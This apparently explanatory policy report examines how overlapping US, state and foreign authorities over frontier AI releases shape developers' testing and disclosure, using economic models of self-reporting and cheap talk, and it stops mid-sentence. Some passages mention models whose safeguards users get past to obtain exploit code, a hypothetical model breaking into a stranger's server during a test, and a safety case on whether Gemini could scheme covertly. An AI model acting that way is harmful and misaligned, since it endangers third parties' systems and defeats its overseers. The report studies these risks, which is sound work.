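# Overlapping regulators and conditional safety clearances for frontier AI releases, and their effect on developer disclosure

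## Who can review, restrict or punish a frontier AI release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the United States, no single authority decides whether such a company may release a new model. Several federal agencies, the states and foreign governments share that power, and clearance from one rarely binds the others. Because these authorities depend on developers for much of what they know about an unreleased model, the division of power affects what developers test for, what they report and whether they ask for a review.

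Four weeks before launch, a company's testers might find that its new model can locate unknown flaws in widely used software and write working code to exploit them, and that a determined user can use prompts to get past the safeguards meant to prevent this. The company can tell the government scientists who test models under a voluntary agreement, an intelligence agency, the export control office, a state government, or EU or UK authorities. Once it tells one of them, it no longer controls who else finds out. It can also patch the safeguards and launch without telling anyone.

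### Disclosure, and the answers a developer can get

Disclosure means giving an authority safety information it lacks, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. Self-reporting is a narrower kind of disclosure, in which a developer tells an authority about its own violation or failure before anyone else finds it. The company in the example has not broken any rules so far, so a call to the government's testers would be disclosure but not self-reporting. If its model had broken into a stranger's server during a test, the same call would probably be self-reporting, and the company's lawyers would want to take part. Overlap means that two or more authorities have power over the same conduct, here the release of one model.

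An authority that hears from the company can give it a binding licence, a conditional clearance, a non-binding opinion or no answer at all.

A binding licence is a permission that the law requires and that the issuing authority must honour while the holder keeps to its terms. No American authority licenses model releases as such. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary federal review of powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this approach as "stopping short of formal licensing or requiring preclearance". The nearest thing to a release licence is an export licence, which covers only whether the model may be exported.

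A conditional clearance permits a release subject to stated limits or later duties, and the authority can withdraw, or revoke, it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave something close to one on 26 June 2026. Two weeks earlier, he had required the developer Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its Mythos and Fable models. He then exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 but kept it for Fable 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

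An opinion letter is a written statement of how an agency views planned conduct, and it usually binds neither courts nor other agencies. One type is the no-action letter, in which agency staff say that they do not intend to recommend enforcement on the facts described. The letter gives only the staff's position, and only on the facts the company supplied. If a company left a faulty safeguard out of its request, the letter would not protect it from enforcement over that safeguard.

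The 2026 federal review gives the government 30 days to examine a model. If the government does not respond in that time, the company may launch, but it cannot tell whether the examiners were satisfied or never looked at the model. It also has no document to show the next agency that asks.

### The authorities in December 2026

Ten bodies, or kinds of body, matter most to an American developer with a finding like this one.

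| Authority | What it can ask for | Can it stop a release? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Early access to models, under voluntary agreements | No | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Early access to "covered frontier models", which its director designates for their advanced cyber capabilities; voluntary | No | No |
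| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Information on vulnerabilities and threats, mainly voluntary | No; its binding directives reach federal civilian agencies, not developers | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office | A licence application and the facts to support it | Yes, in effect, by requiring a licence before foreign nationals get access | Yes, with civil penalties; criminal cases go to the Justice Department |
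| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony, by compulsory demand | Only through an order or injunction against unfair or deceptive conduct | Yes, mainly when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule |
| Justice Department | Documents and testimony, by subpoena or warrant | Only through a court | Yes, by prosecution |
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, under state law | Only through a court | Yes, with civil penalties that a court imposes |
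| State AI offices | Reports that state AI laws require | No | Mostly by leaving the case to the attorney general |
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Documents, and access to the model for evaluation | It gives no approval beforehand, but the Commission can order a model off the EU market | Yes, the Commission can fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early access to models, by agreement | No | No |

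Testing models and punishing developers are mostly the work of different bodies. The EU AI Office is the exception, since it can examine a model and the Commission can then fine the company that made it. A company might reasonably feel safe talking to a tester, but it worries about spillover, in which information given to one authority reaches another that may act on it.

Power to act after a release is also far more common than power to prevent one. Even the export control office, which has the strongest power to hold back a release of any American body, has so far acted after release. Fable 5 was already generally available when Lutnick's letter arrived.

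The Justice Department can prosecute crimes committed with AI, but its power to punish developers is less clear. Executive Order 14409 tells it to give priority to AI-facilitated cybercrime, under the statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. The obvious targets are people who use a model to commit those crimes. It is harder to say whether prosecutors would ever charge a developer over what its own model did in a test, because these offences require intent. A developer deciding whether to self-report a break-in still has to estimate that risk.

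### CAISI and its testing agreements

The company in the example would naturally contact CAISI first, because Lutnick has made it industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the next administration renamed it in 2025. Its name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change fits a September 2026 order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order places no obligation on private companies.

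Anthropic and OpenAI had testing agreements with CAISI from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as every major frontier laboratory in the country, which leaves out Meta.

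According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release, and can do some of the work in classified settings. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced unreleased models. Developers also frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who got past them, which is what the company in the example needs to know, while testing only the public version mostly shows how often the model refuses.

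CAISI has no power to make anyone act on the results. It cannot delay a launch or fine a company that ignores its findings, and developers have no obligation to keep sending it models. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support. Tom's Hardware noted that in May the centre still had no permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one but had passed none of them.

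Telling CAISI about a model carries some risk for the developer. Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency national security experts that CAISI convenes. The process is designed to share information beyond CAISI, with good reason, since a small measurement office needs people who know cyberweapons and pathogens. But NIST announced no limit on what those people's home agencies may do with what they learn. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that companies that take part in the review under Executive Order 14409 may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of their own attack testing, and that the government's store of sensitive model details could attract hackers.

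The centre has also changed since the companies signed. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, left after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the centre's budget in November at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House, under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

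All of this rests on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. Some people welcome the shift because they expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. But a developer that agreed in the spring to show its models to measurement scientists now has to consider that it may be showing them to the president's staff, who have many other ways to influence it.

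Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have also agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays once companies bring in their own evaluators. One answer is that CAISI can use classified knowledge to examine a model, which few private auditors can do. But a company pays its auditor and can end the contract, so disclosing information to an auditor is much less worrying than disclosing it to CAISI.

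### Three forms of overlap

Overlap comes in three forms, and a cure for one may do little for the others.

Sometimes two authorities hold the same power. If the company in the example advertised its model as safe while knowing about the faulty safeguard, the FTC could pursue it for deceiving customers, and so could the attorney general of any state where it had customers. A settlement with the FTC would not by itself stop the states. Testing has the same problem in a milder form, because both CAISI and the NSA now want early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House declared the framework for the NSA's review final on 3 August 2026 without publishing it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models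 remains hidden*. The public record does not show which tester's view would prevail if the two disagreed. This kind of overlap is the easiest to fix, at least in principle, because two agencies with the same power can agree which of them goes first and when the other will accept the result.

In other cases, authorities hold different powers over the same facts. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, when the Commerce Secretary told it on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Mythos or Fable. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To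 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. In March, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has no power over releases, but it is a very large customer.

The facts behind the June letter closely resembled those in the example, with a way around the safeguards on strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the response disproportionate. Public reporting traces the letter to another American company, which had taken its concerns about the flaw to senior officials, so the case does not show that developers are punished for candour. A developer that does not disclose a flaw risks someone else reporting it first, to the authority with the harshest power.

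Agencies can overlap in personnel as well as in powers. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents, though its statement named no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). One of the force's leaders is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). A company that reports to the force is therefore, in part, reporting to the head of an agency that can take it to court. The company would need a promise about how each office may use what the company discloses, because deciding which office goes first would not limit that use.

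Finally, state laws and the EU AI Act impose their own reporting duties, which no federal agency can waive, even if it is satisfied with a release. Only Congress could override the state duties, and the EU duties are beyond the reach of any US authority. Requirements from different governments can also conflict. Lutnick's June letter covered access by "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Read literally, that includes a British tester at the AI Security Institute in London and a Belgian evaluator at the AI Office in Brussels, so Anthropic would have needed a US licence before showing its model to either of them.

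## Testing and reporting with one regulator

This section assumes that a developer faces a single regulator that can test models, hold back a release and impose penalties. No American authority has all of those powers, but this simpler case shows which problems would exist even without overlap. Companies have reasons to hide bad results from even one regulator, or to avoid finding them.

### Why a firm might reveal bad news

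Economists have argued that companies will volunteer bad news even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated this with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst that is consistent with his words, so he does best to give the true number.

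Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose a test gives each developer's model a risk score between 0 and 100, with scores spread evenly over that range, and the regulator restricts a model more heavily the higher it believes the score to be. If no developer publishes its score, the regulator assumes an average of 50, so any developer with a lower score gains by publishing. The remaining developers then have scores between 50 and 100, and the regulator raises its estimate to 75. Developers with scores between 50 and 75 now gain by publishing, which raises the estimate to 87.5. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

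Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for what he called games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision maker. In one of his examples, a firm facing a regulator will disclose everything if communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding.

Grossman's argument also holds only if someone can easily check the statements afterwards. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Frontier developers make both kinds of statement. A regulator can rerun a test to check how many software flaws a model exploited, but it has little way to check a claim that the safeguards are "robust".

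The regulator must also be able to act on its suspicions. In Grossman's model, buyers pay less for an unlabelled box, so the seller labels it. CAISI can assume the worst about a developer that stays away, but it cannot delay that developer's launch, so any pressure to disclose has to come from customers or other parts of the government.

### When silence pays

In the example above, the regulator knew that every developer had run the test. Real regulators often do not know this, so a company's silence can mean either that it has a bad result or that it has no result. Dye (1985) made this argument about company managers and investors. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied it to firms that may not have studied the dangers of their products.

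An example with invented figures shows how much a company can hide this way. Of 120 developers, 30 have not run the test, and their models would score 50 on average. The other 90 have run it, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, the 60 developers with scores below about 67 publish them. The 30 with higher scores, which average about 83, do not publish, and the regulator cannot distinguish them from the 30 that never tested. It therefore assumes that each of these 60 silent developers has their average score of about 67. A developer whose model scored 90 has no reason to correct that estimate.

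This hurts developers that never tested, because the regulator assumes a score of 67 when their true average is 50. They would like to prove their ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify it. A government has a better chance of finding out whether a developer tested, because it can demand documents and take testimony under oath. The fewer developers that could plausibly be ignorant, the harder it is for the others to hide their results by staying silent. If only one in 16 had skipped the test, the cut-off for staying silent would rise from 67 to 80.

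Disclosure can also be expensive, a case Verrecchia analyzed in a 1983 paper. Suppose all the developers have run the test and the regulator knows it, but the expense of disclosing a result is as bad for a developer as 10 extra points of suspicion. Developers with scores above 80 now stay silent. The regulator correctly assumes that the silent ones average 90, and a developer with a score of 85 prefers that to disclosing, which would be as bad as being assumed to have a score of 95.

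For a frontier developer, those costs include staff time, the risk that details of an exploit or a trade secret will leak, and above all delay. Explaining a result can also take a lot of time and effort. Grossman excludes such cases from his argument, giving the example of a doctor who would have to give a patient four years of medical training before the patient could understand the doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers. A developer may have similar trouble explaining to officials why a worrying score overstates the danger.

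Whether the cause is possible ignorance or cost, the results that stay hidden are the worst ones, which the regulator most needs.

### Reporting a violation

So far no one has broken a rule. If the developer's model broke into a stranger's server during a test, the developer would have to either report itself and accept some punishment, or keep quiet and hope nobody finds out.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the basic condition. An offender reports if the penalty after a report is no greater than the penalty for staying silent multiplied by the chance of being caught. Their model leaves out delay, which matters a great deal to a company about to launch a product. Adding it gives this condition for reporting:

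rF + D < qF

F is the full penalty, r is the share of it that the regulator still charges after a report, D is the cost of the delay that a report causes, and q is the chance that the regulator finds out without a report.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the full penalty is $100 million and a company that reports itself pays 10% of it. Reporting also delays the launch, which costs another $15 million. A company that stays silent has a 30% chance of being found out and paying the full penalty. Reporting therefore costs $25 million ($10 million plus $15 million), and staying silent costs an average of $30 million (30% of $100 million). The developer reports, but the margin is only $5 million, so fairly small changes in these figures would reverse the decision.

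| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25m | $30m | Report |
| Chance of being found out falls to 20% | $25m | $20m | Stay silent |
| Cost of delay rises to $25m | $35m | $30m | Stay silent |
| Regulator charges 20% of the penalty after a report | $35m | $30m | Stay silent |
| Full penalty falls to $50m | $20m | $15m | Stay silent |
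| Full penalty rises to $200m | $35m | $60m | Report |

The condition can also be written as (q − r)F > D. Raising the full penalty therefore makes reporting more attractive as long as the regulator charges a self-reporter a smaller share of it than the chance of being caught, because the discount is worth more. If the share is larger than that chance, raising the penalty discourages reporting, as people often assume heavy penalties do.

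A regulator gains from offering the discount because it does not have to investigate companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell showed that this leniency need not encourage carelessness. If the penalty after a report equals the expected penalty for silence, companies have just as much reason to avoid the violation as before. The regulator in the example could achieve this by charging 15%, which would bring the cost of reporting, including the delay, up to $30 million. At 10%, a break-in costs the developer $5 million less than it would without self-reporting, which slightly weakens its reason to prevent one.

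The right discount also depends on when the report arrives. Kaplow and Shavell argue for a large reduction if an offender confesses while the police have little evidence, and a small one once they have a lot of it. They add that an early report can limit the harm, as when a company reports a toxic spill in time to contain it. The same applies to a break-in, since the server's owner can fix the vulnerability only after learning about it.

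A developer's estimate of its chance of being caught can change after the event. For example, it might see that the server's owner has noticed the intrusion, or that weeks have passed without a complaint. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, studied offenders who learn more about their own chance of being caught before they decide whether to report. They found that when those chances are spread evenly, the best penalty discount for reporting is smaller the more the offenders differ from one another. A single discount will therefore suit some developers badly, because a developer that is confident nobody noticed will stay silent even when the discount is large enough to persuade the rest to report.

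Kaplow and Shavell also mention offenders who do not know they have broken a rule, such as a firm unaware that one of its chemicals is a regulated toxin. A developer may be in the same position if nobody reads the logs of its test runs. Kaplow and Shavell thought the reward for reporting was often too small in practice, even where an offender had a good chance of escaping punishment. The condition also assumes that only the regulator offering the discount can punish. A second enforcer could add its own penalty to the one an offender faces after reporting.

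### Duties to disclose and duties to test

A law that makes developers disclose what they find is the obvious remedy for silence, but it also gives them less reason to test, because they would have to reveal a bad result. Matthews and Postlewaite examined testing and disclosure in 1985 for tests that cost nothing, and Polinsky and Shavell later modeled firms that have to pay for them.

In another invented example of the effect, half of 100 developers have dangerous models, but nobody knows which half without a test. A model earns $100 million if the regulator is sure it is safe and $20 million if the regulator is sure it is dangerous. Between those extremes, earnings fall in proportion to the probability of danger that the regulator assigns. The test costs $20 million for 40 of the developers and would cost the other 60 far more than they could gain from it.

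Under a duty to disclose, the regulator knows that a silent developer has not tested. It estimates a 50% chance that the model is dangerous, so an untested model earns $60 million. A developer that tests is equally likely to earn $100 million or $20 million. That also averages $60 million, but the developer has to pay for the test, so no developer tests and the regulator learns nothing about whether the model is dangerous.

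Without the duty, the 40 developers do test. The 20 with safe models announce their results and earn $100 million each. The 20 with dangerous models keep quiet, as do the 60 that never tested. Of these 80 silent developers, 50 have dangerous models, so the regulator becomes more suspicious and each silent developer earns $50 million. A developer that tests can expect $75 million, or $55 million after paying for the test, which is more than the $50 million it would earn without testing.

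The result is less extreme in Polinsky and Shavell's own model. A duty to disclose reduces testing but does not end it, because the firm can still benefit from a test by adjusting its price to the result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure can be better because it leads to more tests, and therefore to more good news for consumers.

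That argument fits frontier AI poorly in one respect, because a regulator mainly wants the bad news, which the 20 developers with dangerous models withhold under the voluntary system. But firms in the theoretical model cannot reduce a risk after discovering it, whereas an AI developer can patch a safeguard or cancel a launch. Testing can therefore make the public safer even if the developer keeps the result secret, provided it acts on that result.

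Developers also have their own reasons to test, since customers ask about security and no company wants its product to attack strangers, so a duty to disclose is unlikely to stop testing altogether. It is more likely to discourage optional tests, such as trying a model with its safeguards removed or looking for a danger that nobody has asked about.

A duty to test can solve this problem. If all 100 developers have to run the test, none can avoid learning the result, so a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can control testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was toxic.

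A duty to test therefore works best if the regulator can name the right test in advance and tell whether the company has run it properly. Both are difficult with frontier models. A model that fails a task on its own may succeed once someone gives it better tools or trains it further, so a company can run the required test with little effort and get a reassuring result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored 10% or less on whether they account for such improvements when they measure a model's capabilities. Nine scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, for which a regulator cannot specify a test.

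### What developers have promised governments

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they intend to find and control catastrophic risks. All 12 companies published theirs after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The companies differ most in how firmly they promise to tell governments what they find. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies. G42 promises its fuller reports to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its baseline standard, and to tell AI safety institutes about worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon scored 75% for describing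 specific ways to share threat information.

Google DeepMind scored 50%. It listed the kinds of information it would share, but said only that it "aims" to tell "appropriate government authorities". This applies only if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses a material risk to public safety. OpenAI scored 10% because it mentioned working with governments but didn't specify what it would tell them. Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less.

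These scores measure what companies have written, and the companies may do more or less in practice. OpenAI already had its testing agreement with CAISI, so its 10% does not mean that it told the government almost nothing. Companies can also change their promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but its August version says only that "we may notify" them. Anthropic issued a new version of its framework while Stelling and colleagues were working on their paper, so the promises described above may have changed.

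A vague promise is safer for a company because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". The buyers in Grossman's model would treat "may" as "will not", so a company that intended to report would have to say so. Governments show little sign of reading the frameworks so harshly.

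Outside evaluators have even less to rely on. None of the 12 companies promised to let them write their reports independently and without suppression.

### The price of publishing a safety case

Google DeepMind has gone further than most developers in one kind of disclosure by publishing a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that its tests showed Gemini did not have both.

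*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports serious gaps in the argument. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and the reviewers could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. They also disputed that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update that nobody had tried to hide. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

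The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. In that time, they completed only one round of criticism, with little input from the company. A regulator doing the same work in the four weeks before a launch would need about four full-time people.

Barrett and colleagues worry that publishing such criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases in future. They tried to limit the risk by keeping the critique constructive and giving Google DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft. They offer no evidence that any developer has held back for this reason, but a company that publishes its argument risks bad publicity that rivals avoid by publishing nothing. Barrett and colleagues thought Google DeepMind's case was unusually explicit among public justifications for releasing frontier models. Readers should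 probably think worse of the rivals, but those companies have published no safety cases to criticise.

Barrett and colleagues recommend controlled disclosure for evidence that is too sensitive to publish. The developer states publicly that further evidence exists, explains its role in the argument and, where possible, shows it to trusted reviewers. This would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad result by claiming ignorance, because the regulator would know the evidence existed. But by announcing that it has more evidence, the developer also tells every other authority what to ask for.

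## How a second enforcer changes the decision to disclose

With a single regulator, the developer whose model broke into a stranger's server had only a narrow reason to report it. Reporting cost $25 million, and staying silent cost $30 million on average. Now suppose a state attorney general can also punish the company for the break-in. The regulator's promise of leniency does not bind the attorney general, who may learn of the report and use it against the company.

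### Adding a second penalty

Let F2 be the full penalty that the attorney general can obtain. If the company reports to the regulator, the attorney general learns of it with probability s and then charges a share r2 of that penalty. If the company stays silent, the attorney general finds out anyway with probability q2. The company reports if

rF + D + (s × r2 × F2) < qF + (q2 × F2)

The left side is the cost of reporting, and the right side is the expected cost of silence. The attorney general adds an expected penalty of s × r2 × F2 to the left side and q2 × F2 to the right, where F2 is the extra penalty. A second enforcer therefore discourages reporting if s × r2 is greater than q2, and encourages it if s × r2 is smaller. The size of F2 determines only how strong the effect is.

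In the invented example, suppose the attorney general can obtain $60 million and has a 50% chance of hearing about a report and a 10% chance of catching a silent company. If the attorney general offers no leniency, the expected cost of reporting is the original $25 million plus half of $60 million, or $55 million. The expected cost of silence is the original $30 million plus a tenth of $60 million, or $36 million, so the company now stays silent.

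| Attorney general's policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power to punish | $25m | $30m | Report |
| No leniency, 10% chance of catching a silent company | $55m | $36m | Stay silent |
| Charges 10% after a report, same chance | $28m | $36m | Report |
| No leniency, 50% chance of catching a silent company | $55m | $60m | Report |

In the last row, the attorney general is as likely to learn of the break-in if the developer stays silent as if it reports. This adds $30 million to the expected cost of either choice, so disclosure keeps its original $5 million advantage. A second enforcer that is good at detecting incidents can therefore preserve the incentive to disclose even without offering leniency.

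The regulator cannot offset the attorney general's penalty alone. Even if it waived its own penalty completely, reporting would cost the company $45 million ($15 million for the delay and $30 million from the attorney general), while silence would cost $36 million. The extra penalty does not have to be large to keep the company silent. With these probabilities, anything above $12.5 million is enough, so three states that can each obtain $5 million would have the same effect.

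Even an attorney general who cared only about collecting penalties would have a reason to offer a discount. Charging a third of the penalty after a report would lower the cost of reporting to $35 million. The company would then report, and the attorney general could expect to collect $10 million. Without a discount, the company would not report, and the attorney general would collect only $6 million on average. But once the company has reported, the attorney general gains by charging the full penalty. The discount therefore works only if the company trusts it beforehand, which probably requires a rule or a written agreement.

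The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. One is that a regulator that discovers the break-in itself may tell the attorney general, just as it would pass on a company's report. If it did so half the time, the attorney general's chance of catching a silent company would rise from 10% to about 24%, and silence would cost about $44 million. The company would still stay silent, but it would save less by doing so.

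The company could also report to both enforcers. The attorney general would then certainly find out, but might give a discount that a company exposed by a leak would not get. If both charged 10%, reporting to both would cost $31 million, which is less than the cost of silence.

The company also has to estimate s, the chance of spillover. In the example without leniency, it should report if its estimate is below about 18%. A cautious lawyer would probably assume a higher chance, because staff from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests. Other penalties, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models, are hard to express in dollars.

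Finally, the model allows only two choices, while a real company can disclose something vague.

### California's training data law

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's AB 2013 gives developers good reasons to be vague. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. It names no enforcement agency, so the state attorney general would probably have to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

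An honest summary can expose the developer to much more serious claims under copyright or privacy law. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may therefore rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. If a court counted 100 violations, the penalty would be $250,000. A summary that raised the chance of losing a $100 million copyright case by one percentage point would cost the developer $1 million on average.

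Copyright owners are the second enforcer in the condition above, and almost everything about them discourages disclosure. They can read a public summary, so s is close to 1, and they have no reason to be lenient. They would also struggle to find out by other means that their work was used, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing its text, so q2 is low.

OpenAI and Google posted short, general statements. Google used one statement for all its generative AI services and admitted that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail, but Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three summaries was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech.

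A vague summary lets a company claim to have complied while giving plaintiffs little they can use. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislation name one primary agency, fund it adequately and set penalties in proportion to the violation. This would make the duty harder to ignore, but it would not stop a copyright owner from using an honest summary in court. The penalty for withholding information would have to outweigh that risk. The EU can fine companies up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover for breaching some of its AI transparency rules.

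### One statement to two audiences

Vague statements raise a further problem because a company often has to say the same thing to people who will use it differently. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies claims that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can verify. A developer's statement that its safeguards are "robust" is close to such a claim.

In the model, a sender knows which of two situations is true, and each of two audiences chooses an action after hearing the sender's claim. The sender may gain or lose when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A private claim to one audience is credible only if the sender has no reason to lie in either situation. When both audiences hear the claim, the sender adds up the gains and losses from the two audiences in each situation, and the claim is credible only if neither total is negative.

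Suppose a developer's safeguards are either weak or sound. The numbers here are invented and show what the developer gains or loses when an agency knows which. If CAISI's testers know, the developer gains 4 in either case, because the testers help repair weak safeguards and do not waste its time on sound ones. If the export control office knows, the developer gains 10 when the safeguards are sound but loses 10 when they are weak, because the office then requires a licence.

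The developer will be honest with the testers in private. If the export control office is also listening, the developer gains 4 but loses 10 by admitting that its safeguards are weak, so it says they are sound whether or not they are. Neither the testers nor the office then learns anything from the claim. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, because the presence of one audience prevents honest communication with the other.

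A milder response from the export control office would change the result. If the developer lost only 3 with that office by admitting weak safeguards, it would still gain 1 overall from being honest. The office could then believe a statement it would have no reason to believe if it were the only audience, because the testers' presence gives the developer a reason to tell the truth.

A company that would lie to each of two audiences separately can be honest when it addresses them together. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that always wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the firm in private, but in public the firm has to weigh how its statement affects both. A frontier developer has a similar conflict if it wants customers to think its model is very good at hacking and regulators to think it is harmless. Its public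 claims can be credible if impressing customers matters more to it when the model is strong, and reassuring regulators matters more when the model is weak.

Even then, the company may prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who wants to keep both candidates for a single promotion. Each will stay as long as she has a reasonable chance of getting it, so the boss gains by refusing to say who will be promoted.

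Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested this kind of game in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication with the first. The result suggests that people notice who else is listening, though players in an experiment have much less at stake than a company does.

Farrell and Gibbons's theory does not cover test results that a regulator can check for itself, or reputation, which matters to a developer that will bring its next model to the same testers in a few months. But in cases of subversion, they expect the sender to tell the truth privately to the one audience it can be honest with. A developer can do that only if the agency it talks to can keep the information confidential.

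### Documents that lose their privilege

American law makes it especially hard for a company to share some documents with one agency and keep them from everyone else. A company that suspects its model has broken into a server will often ask lawyers to investigate. Attorney-client privilege generally lets the company keep its confidential communications with them out of court, and the work-product doctrine similarly protects material they prepare for a lawsuit.

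But if the company voluntarily gives the lawyers' report to one agency, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that it has given up the privilege against everyone. Private plaintiffs and other agencies can demand the report too. Companies have asked the courts to accept selective waiver, under which they would lose the protection only against the agency that received the documents.

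The Eighth Circuit accepted this idea in Diversified Industries v. Meredith in 1978. The company had given the Securities and Exchange Commission a law firm's report on possible bribery, and the court let it withhold the report from a private plaintiff. The judges worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate their own conduct.

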